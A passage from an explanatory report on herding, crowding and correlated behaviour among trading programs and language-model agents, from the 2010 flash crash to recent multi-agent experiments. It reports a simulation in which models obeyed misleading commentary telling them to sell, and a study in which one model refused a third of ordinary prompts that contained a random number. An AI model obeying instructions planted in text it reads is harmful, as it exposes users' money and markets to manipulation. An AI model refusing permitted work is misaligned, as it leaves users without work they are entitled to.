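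Easley and colleagues measured the toxicity of order flow with a metric called VPIN. To calculate it, they divided trading into blocks of equal volume and estimated how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. If a block of 10,000 contracts consists of 7,000 sales and 3,000 purchases, the imbalance is 4,000, or 40%. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. They found that toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash. They argued that the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed in the market, and proposed a futures contract on VPIN that would let these providers manage the risk.

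Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that this was incorrect and that they did not advocate the method being criticized. The disagreement matters for early warning, because a measure that peaks after a crash is of little use as an alarm. It matters less for explaining the crash, because market makers could have feared informed sellers whether or not VPIN detects that fear. The audit-trail data show that market makers' trading changed but not why.

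Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, look instead at the links between markets. Normally a large seller of E-minis can reach buyers of SPY indirectly, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell SPY. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only buyers in the E-mini market. A sale that the combined markets could easily absorb may then be too large for that market alone.

Prices in different places should drift apart when this happens, and they did. Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that unusually large price gaps appeared seconds before the crash, both between the E-mini and SPY and between exchanges trading the same share. The pattern held for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. For 3M, an industrial company, the price on the BATS exchange moved away from the prices on other exchanges just before the steep fall. Yueshen writes in INSEAD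 Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

At its widest, the gap between the E-mini and SPY exceeded 1%. A trader could have made an immediate profit by buying the E-mini and selling SPY, so something was preventing or deterring arbitrage. The crash also hurt the large seller, whose cost Yueshen puts at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6% of the value of the sale.

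Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Price gaps show that arbitrage had weakened but not why, and fast, violent price movements could themselves have scared arbitrageurs away. Their account also needs a large seller, so it more complements than competes with the regulators' explanation. Arbitrage helped to absorb the program's early sales, and its breakdown would explain why later sales had a much larger effect.

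### False orders and late data

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to the charges, Sarao repeatedly placed large sell orders at prices above what any buyer was offering. The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not settle whether his orders had caused the crash.

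The case against Sarao is stronger than the small scale of his trading suggests. CME publishes the E-mini order book, including offers up to ten price steps from the last trade, which means that many programs can read the same false information at once. One trader could in principle trigger selling across the whole market by distorting this shared signal. Experts for the government found that large imbalances in this part of the book affected later prices.

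Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, using a record of every change in the order book to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, in a pattern consistent with his spoofing. But on a sample of days, such imbalances had little or no relationship to later price movements, and any effect they found was minuscule. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash and found the sell-program account consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs were reading these distant orders and that this drove other traders away.

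They also found a fault in another shared signal, the public feed of share trades. It began to report SPY trades late at almost the same time as the steep fall began, and the delay kept growing. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label these trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who saw prices they could not trust had good reason to stop buying, and the label could have shown them which prices to ignore.

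Heavy trading may equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues described their findings as preliminary. The pause's role is also less clear, because the label appeared shortly after the five-second halt and either could have helped to bring buyers back. Heavy message traffic was not enough to cause a crash, since on 9 August 2011 the E-mini market handled even more messages during a similar decline without a sudden collapse.

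### One signal or missing buyers

The evidence fits a loss of liquidity among traders who followed different rules better than it fits a crowd reacting alike to one signal. The sell program set its pace by trading volume, while high-frequency traders responded to short-term price movements and their own holdings. Arbitrageurs compared prices between markets, and stop-loss orders took effect at preset prices. Each trader's actions still changed the prices, volumes or offers that the others acted on.

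During the fall, fundamental buyers bought about 50,000 more contracts than they sold, roughly ten times the usual amount. During the 23-minute recovery, fundamental sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts net, more than during the fall, but buyers bought just as many. Heavy selling continued while prices rose, so the main difference between the fall and the recovery was the increase in buying.

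A common input may still explain why buyers disappeared together. If many firms had programmed their systems to withdraw after a certain price movement, or when their data looked unreliable, they would have cancelled their offers at the same moment without copying one another. The data centres in Virginia disconnected through the same kind of synchronization. Stop-loss orders also caused synchronized selling in the share market, on a smaller scale.

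Nobody has established how large this common response was. Outside analysts do not have the specifications of the programs running that afternoon, and they cannot rerun the day without the sell program or the data delays. Most probably, one large trader selling regardless of price entered a volatile market, and intermediaries with limited capacity passed the contracts on until too few buyers remained. This could have happened even if the traders' programs were not similar.

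## Herding among trading algorithms and AI traders

The programs trading during the flash crash followed different rules. When programs follow similar rules, they tend to hold the same shares, and a loss can force them all to sell at once. This happened to quantitative hedge funds, which choose investments with statistical models, in August 2007.

### Crowded positions in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative share funds suffered unprecedented losses before their strategies rebounded that Friday. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied hedge fund returns and simulated one common strategy in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They suggested that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash. Its sales would have moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then reached their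 own limits on losses and borrowing and had to sell too.

Many of these funds owned shares that their models rated highly and bet against those they rated poorly. A fund that closes such a portfolio sells the first group and buys back the second. Other funds with the same portfolio then lose money on both groups, even if the market as a whole hardly moves.

Borrowing turns these losses into further sales. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and $400 million in loans, all invested in shares, and is not allowed to hold shares worth more than five times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, it loses $5 million. With $95 million of its own money left, it can hold at most $475 million of shares, but it still has $495 million. It therefore has to sell $20 million, or about 4% of its holdings.

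Suppose that selling $1 billion of these shares lowers their price by 1%. If funds with this limit together hold $5 billion of the shares, a 1% fall leads to $200 million of sales and a further fall of 0.2%. The loop gain is 0.2, and the price ends up about 1.25% lower. If they hold $20 billion, the gain is 0.8 and the total fall is about 5%. If they hold $30 billion, the gain is 1.2, so each round of selling is larger than the last until the funds have little left to sell or new buyers arrive.

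Each fund's borrowing is the same in all three cases, so a fund cannot see the danger in its own accounts. The danger depends on how many others hold the same shares, which traders call crowding. Khandani and Lo could not see individual funds' trades, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The quick rebound supports it, because prices often recover after a forced sale but are less likely to after bad news about the companies.

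### Correlated trades in currency markets

Trading programs can also act alike without doing visible harm. Alain Chaboud, Benjamin Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied trading in euros, dollars and yen between 2003 and 2007. Their data, from the large electronic trading platform EBS, showed whether a person or a computer made each trade.

They found that computers traded with one another less often than random matching would predict, which suggests that the programs' strategies were highly correlated. Every trade needs a buyer and a seller, so programs that all want to buy at the same moment will rarely trade together. But this correlation did not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average", and an earlier version of the paper found no evident causal link between algorithmic trading and higher volatility.

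In one common strategy, programs profit from mismatched exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 143 yen. If it trades at 143.20, a program can buy euros with dollars, sell them for yen and change the yen back into dollars at a small profit. Many programs may spot the gap and make the same trades within a fraction of a second. Their trades raise the euro's price in dollars and lower it in yen until the gap closes and they stop. Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading made such gaps less frequent.

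In this currency-market case, each trade removes part of the reason for the next one, whereas in August 2007 each sale caused losses that gave other funds a reason to sell. Correlated trading can therefore steady one market and destabilize another. The currency market is also extremely liquid, which lowers the loop gain.

The two findings also cover different conditions. An average over several years can hide a few days of severe losses. Sabkha and Jbir (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, found that higher AI adoption was associated with lower financial-system stress in normal times, but that AI could amplify collective movements during periods of stress. Their first result is a correlation and does not show that AI lowered the stress.

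### Language models in a herding experiment

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now trade. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether these models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 financial professionals in London traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

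The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Before each trade, every trader states what they would do after a good hint and after a bad one. A trader who would buy after a good hint and sell after a bad one is following the hint. A trader who would buy in either case is ignoring it, and is herding if most earlier traders bought.

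In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects every trade. Suppose earlier buying has raised it to 70, meaning the asset has a 70% chance of being worth 100. A good hint raises that chance to about 84%, and a bad one lowers it to 50%. The asset is then worth about 84 or 50 to the trader, so following the hint is always the more profitable choice. The language models followed the hint in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

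In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly because the market maker assumes only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. After several purchases, the price can still be so low that buying is profitable even after a bad hint. In this version, the models followed their hints in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

Part of the 97% reflected a mistake rather than good judgement. Hansen and Lee (2026) calculated that herding would have been the more profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never chose it. In one round, four of the six previous traders had bought and one had sold. The price was 62, and the asset was worth 83 on average even to a trader with a bad hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out all the information from the earlier trades, calculated that a bad hint meant a value of 30, and chose to sell.

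Hansen and Lee then added a prompt that told the models when herding was profitable. With this prompt, the models bought or sold regardless of their hints in 59% of decisions, up from zero, and their average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. Firms that use language models for trading are likely to give them similar guidance, so their models may not trade as independently as the unguided ones did.

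The professionals did not herd much either. They followed the crowd in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. More often, they ignored their hints by not trading. The models' advantage in avoiding herds is therefore much smaller than the gap between 97% and 51%.

Results also varied between models. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its hints in 37% of decisions and Llama 3 in 98%. All four models are now well behind the best available, and Hansen and Lee caution that later models may behave differently.

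The models followed 99% of their hints when green meant good and red meant bad, but only 51% when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. After the swap, the models did the opposite of what the hints implied in a quarter of decisions. These models all learn such colour associations from human writing, so different models could make the same mistake at the same time.

The experiment gives each trader a separate hint, so it tests whether traders copy each other but not whether they react the same way to the same news. Hansen and Lee left the effects of similar models to future research.

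### Similar models and shared information

*Fin-Bias* (2026) measured how closely language models' views on shares matched human analysts' ratings. Commercial models such as GPT-5 generally scored between the mid-80s and low 90s out of 100, even when the text they read omitted the rating. When the text included the rating, many models averaged above 90. The commercial models therefore seem to agree with analysts mostly because they draw the same conclusion from the same text, and only slightly because they copy the rating.

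Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether models also resemble one another. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and compared the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar between pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests.

Similarity among the models limits the benefit of adding more of them, as with the correlated water heaters. The variance of the remainders was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging many models could not reduce it below about 0.010.

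Using models from different companies did not clearly help, but the evidence is thin. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and very few of them match two models from the same company. The pairs also overlap, since each model belongs to six of them, so the link with ability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs.

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The models received a noisy estimate of this value, and the price followed the true value more closely when more models took part. As with the currency programs, correlated trading helped because it corrected a mispricing.

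The result reversed when the models also read misleading commentary. In every round, all of them saw eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. After the true value rose, the models should have bought, but many followed the comments and sold.

These comments spread a false rumour and also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the simulation partly measures how readily models follow instructions in the text they read. Each market contained only one type of model, and the researchers ran each condition just three times. They compared only three types, too few to establish that more capable models make markets riskier. The simulation does establish that the same correlated trading can correct prices or distort them, depending on the information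 the traders share.

Whether language models inflate bubbles also depends on the set-up. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) found that models priced an asset close to its true value. Hansen and Lee point out that these traders had all the information they needed to calculate that value. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, AI traders expected recent price movements to continue and acted strongly on those expectations. Such traders buy because the price has risen, which raises it further. The paper also found that changing the prompts could alter these habits.

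### Evidence from real markets

Little of this evidence comes from AI agents trading real money. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026) found no study that had applied a standard herding measure to live trading by such agents. One such measure compares the share of investors buying a particular stock with the share buying stocks in general. If 75% are buying that stock and 55% are buying stocks in general, the herding score is the 20-point difference minus the difference expected by chance. Supervisors would need records from many firms to calculate this score for AI agents, but the studies in the survey each cover a single firm or a simulation.

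In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) published live trading data from two groups of agents that their own company operates. In one group, 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. When the researchers had several leading models replay 416 recorded situations, they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the decisions. This does not show whether the agents would herd, because models can make different decisions of similar quality.

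*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) looked for herding in public cryptocurrency data. The researchers trained simulated traders to follow the herd, manipulate prices or trade rationally, then searched the data for similar patterns. They associated herd-following with frequent but shallow market stress. Their method can find trading that resembles simulated herding, but it cannot determine whether a person or an AI agent was behind it.

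The strongest field evidence concerns investors who consult a chatbot. If ChatGPT leads many small investors to similar conclusions, their trades should become less alike when it stops working. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests this using 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

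Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during the outages, and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, versus 17% at the comparison times. Volatility fell by 9%. The part that came from market-wide movements fell by 27.5%, and the part specific to individual companies fell by 12.1%. Trading also became slightly cheaper.

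This similarity did not seem to come from better information. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors tended to precede further price falls over the next few minutes, but prices recovered within days. He interprets this as a shared overreaction.

The outages are a useful natural experiment because investors could not have planned for them, but the data do not show who was using ChatGPT or what it told them. The sample contains more than 1.5 million observations, but market-wide volatility is the same for all the shares at any moment, so the volatility result is effectively based on only 21 episodes. Some investors may have switched to another chatbot, which would make the estimated effects too small. The study also concerns people who ask for advice and then decide for themselves, and fully automated agents could respond faster.

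### Warnings about common models

Regulators' warnings go further than this evidence. In a February 2025 speech on hypothetical scenarios for AI, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk (quoted in Fishman 2025). He added that agents told to maximize profits might converge on the same strategies and fuel bubbles and crashes. According to Hansen and Lee, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, raised a related concern in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated.

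Politicians took up the issue once ordinary investors could use trading agents. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the US broker Public began offering them in March 2026, and its larger rival Robinhood followed in May. In June, seven members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), warned the SEC that agents with similar training could make correlated trades and amplify market stress. They asked how the SEC would police such trading.

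The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulated investors that learn by trial and error when to withdraw money from a fund. They coordinated on withdrawals that left all of them worse off, whereas the collusion that other researchers have found among pricing algorithms benefits the algorithms involved.

Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting dependence on any single AI model before problems occur. If Ross and colleagues are right that capable models from different companies resemble one another, using several suppliers would reduce the risk by less than regulators might hope. It could still protect against a fault in one supplier's model, such as a bad update.

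Observers may also respond differently once they know that many traders use the same AI. If ten investors buy after asking the same AI, their purchases may provide only one piece of evidence, rather than the ten they would provide after separate research. In a theoretical model by Wang, a shared AI signal can speed up herding, but it also makes a run of identical choices less convincing, so people may rely more on their own information.

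Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents might instead defer more to one another under stress. To test this, they propose repeating Hansen and Lee's experiment with less time to decide or with conflicting hints. They think how herding changes under stress matters more for supervisors than its usual level.

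## Experiments with language-model agents that share a message or a resource

When a share price rises, some buyers decide against buying before they trade, but drivers choosing a road or programs choosing a server may find out that it is crowded only after they have committed to it. These drivers and programs do best when they spread out, which is difficult for agents that reason in the same way from the same message.

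### A warning that kept drivers on the crowded road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with a commuting game. Every morning, 50 simulated commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. If all the commuters take the same road, they need 100 minutes.

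Each commuter was a separate call to gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the last five days, the morning's traffic broadcast, and a request to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers ran a 60-morning simulation ten times for each of four broadcasts.

| Broadcast | Median travel time (minutes) | What the agents did |
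|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost all changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | About two thirds changed roads each morning |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | They stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 | About 96% used the same road |

Commuters who tossed a coin would need 60.8 minutes on average, so none of the broadcasts did as well as chance.

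Without a broadcast, the agents synchronized by reacting to the traffic. In one run, the random split on the first morning was 21 to 29, and the split on the second was 29 to 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. From then on, most agents had the same bad trip each morning, drew the same conclusion and moved together.

The researchers also simulated commuters using simple learning programs that estimate each road's travel time from experience and usually pick the faster one. These commuters stayed close to an even split without a broadcast but swung between the roads once they all received the previous day's travel times. The same broadcast had made the language models steadier, so its effect depends on how the agents use it.

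The warning kept almost all the agents on the busy road, because they expected other drivers to move to the emptier one. The other road therefore stayed nearly empty, and the next morning's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. With 47 agents on the busy road and three on the other, the trip on the busy road took 95 minutes. Any agent on it could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. Few tried, and those who reached the other road typically went back the next morning. All ten groups were still stuck in this pattern when the researchers stopped after 100 mornings.

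In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons fit the pattern, though a model's stated reason may not have caused its choice.

A stationary crowd costs as much as a moving one. If a fraction p of the commuters takes one road, the average travel time is

60 + 160(p − ½)²

With p at 0.96, the average travel time is about 94 minutes, whether the crowd changes roads every morning or never. On the 31st morning, the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times, and one kind of crowd turned into the other. Almost every agent chose the empty road at once and filled it. Over the following mornings, the average fell to around 70 minutes.

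### Warning only some of the drivers

Warning a minority worked better than warning everyone or no one. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when all the agents received travel times, 95 when all received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the other 15 received travel times.

About 70% of agents given travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those given the warning. If a fraction x of agents receives the warning and the rest receive travel times, the expected share on the emptier road is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.04x, which equals one half when x is about 0.3. The actual splits were less even than predicted, partly because the agents behaved differently in a mixed group. An operator would also need to know in advance how its users' models respond to each message, and these responses differed widely between models.

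Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but the warning lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. Neither model got stuck on one road. gpt-5.4-mini didn't get stuck either when it used low or medium reasoning, and its average trip time under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to 70 with low reasoning and 75 with medium.

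Reasoning had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default reasoning setting, it got stuck on one road in all ten runs, including the five with the plain tip and no warning, but it did not get stuck with reasoning switched off. The wording of the warning also mattered. When the researchers rephrased it in two ways for gpt-5.4-mini, one version had the same effect as the original and the other had a milder effect, with an average of 83 minutes.

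### People in the same game

The researchers then paid 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the six groups that received travel times and 61.8 minutes in the six that received the tip with the warning. Both averages are about what a group of 20 would get by tossing coins. Groups of 20 gpt-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

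People interpreted the message differently. Some took the recommended road on most mornings and others kept avoiding it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Of 100 agents given the warning, 98 took the recommended road less than 10% of the time.

Another 240 people played in groups that included gpt-5.4-mini agents, all with the tip and the warning. They knew that some players were AI but not how many.

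| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. They could not restore balance, because even if all five people take one road, the 15 agents on the other still need 80 minutes. The agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's, a difference that is not visible in the group average. If those agents had been travelling on behalf of customers, the customers would have borne the delays. The groups that needed the most people filled up first, so differences between early and late recruits may explain part of the pattern.

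### Shared codes and shared descriptions

Agents could avoid crowding by choosing at random, but they need a source of randomness. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that some models derive it from whatever text they receive.

In the study's group task, four agents decide separately whether to participate. The target participation rate is one third, and the group's loss is the squared difference between the actual rate and the target. Each prompt also includes an identifier, a long random code unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the code as a number between 0 and 1 and to participate if that number was below one third.

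This worked about as well as independent random choice when each agent had its own code. When all four agents had the same code, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 19% and 22% expected from independent choices.

The variance formula for correlated water heaters explains the loss. Four independent agents, each participating with a probability of one third, have an expected loss of (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056. Perfectly correlated agents lose four times as much, 0.222, because they behave like a single agent. With shared codes, GPT-6 Sol lost 0.21 and Gemini lost 0.19, more than the 0.111 a group would lose if nobody ever participated. The average participation rate stayed the same, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem.

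The identical prompts were not enough to cause this agreement. Without any code, 39% of GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance. GPT-6 Luna used the codes less consistently, and only 33% of its groups were unanimous when they shared a code.

Giving each agent a different code does not always help. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so codes created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. When read as numbers, the codes in the experiment were all far below one third, and more than 90% of the GPT-6 Sol and Gemini agents participated. Explicitly telling agents to choose independently, with a probability of one third, reduced but did not eliminate the correlation caused by a shared code. GPT-6 Sol's groups were still unanimous 61% of the time, compared with an expected 18%, and Gemini's were unanimous 69% of the time, compared with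 an expected 40%.

The format in which software presents a situation to agents can determine whether they synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents move around a circle with no instruction to line up. At each step, an agent reads where the others are relative to itself and chooses to move forward, stay or move back.

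With gpt-5.4-mini, all 12 groups lined up when the agents read a summary of six numbers, but none did when they read a histogram listing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. With Claude Haiku 4.5, when each choice moved an agent by a larger step, every group with the histogram lined up and no group with the summary did. The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash only on fixed arrangements, where changing the description also changed its choices.

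The summary leaves out some of the histogram's detail, so the agents did not have quite the same information. But gpt-5.4-mini also responded differently when the researchers put the same six numbers in a table. They did not test whether that change alone could synchronize a group. Unlike a program that manages a battery or a server, the agents on the circle had no goal. A clear goal might make the format matter less.

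### Measuring how alike models are

The road game suggests that copies of one model behave alike but does not measure how alike they are in general. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this with 12 simple requests, such as naming any city, colour or month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as a partner they could not communicate with, or for giving a different one.

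The experiment involved 301 people and 16 models: two Claude models, four from DeepSeek, two Gemini models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Llama 3.3, two versions of Phi-4 and two of Qwen3. Each model's partner was another copy of itself. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer for people, the average model and four individual models.

| | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
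|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of the 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity between agents without a reward, and "strategic monoculture" for the adjustment agents make in response to one. Most models adjusted in the right direction. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time without a reward but only 12% when rewarded for differing, though people still did better.

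Agents could easily differ by choosing at random. Two agents that each pick one of the 12 months at random agree about 8% of the time, and two that randomly pick any city in the world almost never do. Models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but this fails if every copy thinks of the same obscure answer. Models did better when asked to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, also helped, but people remained better at differing even at extreme temperature settings.

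Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of one model. Without a reward, they still agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that models behaved similarly when making trading decisions.

Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and most of the models are now well behind the best available. The reasoning models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were much better than GPT-4o at giving different answers. GPT-6 Luna's behaviour in the road game a year later suggests that neither newer models nor more reasoning will reliably fix the problem.

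### The El Farol problem

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur illustrated the difficulty of spreading out with the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable only if the bar is not too crowded, and everyone has to decide at the same time, without consulting the others, whether to go. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because they all go if they expect an empty bar and all stay at home if they expect a crowd.

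If each of N people independently goes with probability C/N, where C is the bar's capacity, attendance will match capacity on average but exceed it on some nights. Simple programs that learn from past attendance can also keep it close to capacity, provided they use different rules.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language models play this game as stand-ins for programs that request energy, bandwidth or computing power. In the main comparison, four agents share a capacity of two. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. If each agent decided by a coin toss, they would exceed it in 31.25% of rounds.

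Coin tosses are a demanding standard because the game does not reward agents for avoiding overload. An agent wins by going when there is room or by staying away when there is not. With four agents, one who stays away wins only if the other three all go, so going is usually the better bet. If all four choose independently with the same probability of going, that probability must be about 65% for none of them to gain by changing it, and demand then exceeds capacity in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore overloaded the resource about as often as self-interested agents would, and the larger models did so more often.

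The difference between larger and smaller models may not come from their size. Mori and Johnson varied several conditions at once in their 43 experiments, including the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness to the agents' choices. They caution that these conditions may have differed between the two sets of models, and they give no margins of error.

In a separate set of runs with three agents and a capacity of one, demand exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds when all the agents had cautious personalities and in 89% when all had optimistic ones. A slightly different mix of personalities could therefore account for much of the 19-percentage-point gap between larger and smaller models.

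### When diversity makes overload worse

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether mixing different agents reduces crowding depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents shared a capacity that ranged from one to six. They ran on very small, old models that could fit on a phone or a vehicle. Two agents used GPT-2, and the other five each used a different model: GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models and two OPT models.

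Each agent's model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one, without reasoning about the game. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting the resource. Some agents tended to follow their model's prediction and others to do the opposite. In some versions, they adjusted this tendency as they learned which choices worked.

Diverse models and learning led to more overload than Johnson's simplest baseline when capacity was less than about half the number of agents, but cut overload to almost zero when capacity was well above half. When agents could also sense one another's groupings, they typically formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. A group of three fits within a capacity of four but exceeds a capacity of two.

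This is evidence against diversity as a general cure, but not for monoculture. Johnson calculated the baseline for agents that independently request the resource with probability C/N, as in the El Farol example, rather than by running identical language models. With seven agents and a capacity of two, such agents overload the resource about 32% of the time. Their probability depends on the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the language-model agents knew. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst under scarcity.

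Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations. This works only if each car chooses at random, independently of the others, because identical cars that followed a fixed rule would all request a charger at once.

### Correct information and idle servers

A shared message can also cause crowding when it is accurate and useful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each of 16 agents has one job to complete before a deadline. Server A can process six jobs per round and server B two. Server A has failed and recovered, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable.

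In the main test, nine jobs remained and there was one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to A. If every agent chose A, they would complete six jobs. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 74%, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 crowded A even though both used a medium level of reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time when told that nine agents were competing.

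Some models did better when each agent's prompt included a different random number, with no explanation of its purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6.0, and Gemini completed 7.25 instead of 5.0. When every agent in a group got the same number, the two models completed 5.1 and 5.5 respectively. The share of requests that went to A was almost the same whether the numbers were different or shared, so the gain came from differences between agents in the same group. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, GPT-6 Luna barely responded to them, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained one.

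Crowding did no harm when there was enough room or time. If only six jobs remained, A could process them all, and if there was a second round, the rejected jobs could still finish. So a group of agents could behave identically for months and cause problems only on a day when the resource was nearly full.

The researchers also tested GPT-6 Luna with both servers working normally and the previous round's request counts visible to the agents. All 16 agents chose A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all returned to A. When the agents could not see the counts, jobs finished sooner because the rejected agents mostly tried A again.

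### Popularity that feeds on itself

The agents in the road and server games crowded together without copying one another. Agents can also crowd together by copying when they see which options are popular. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose songs by unfamiliar bands, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

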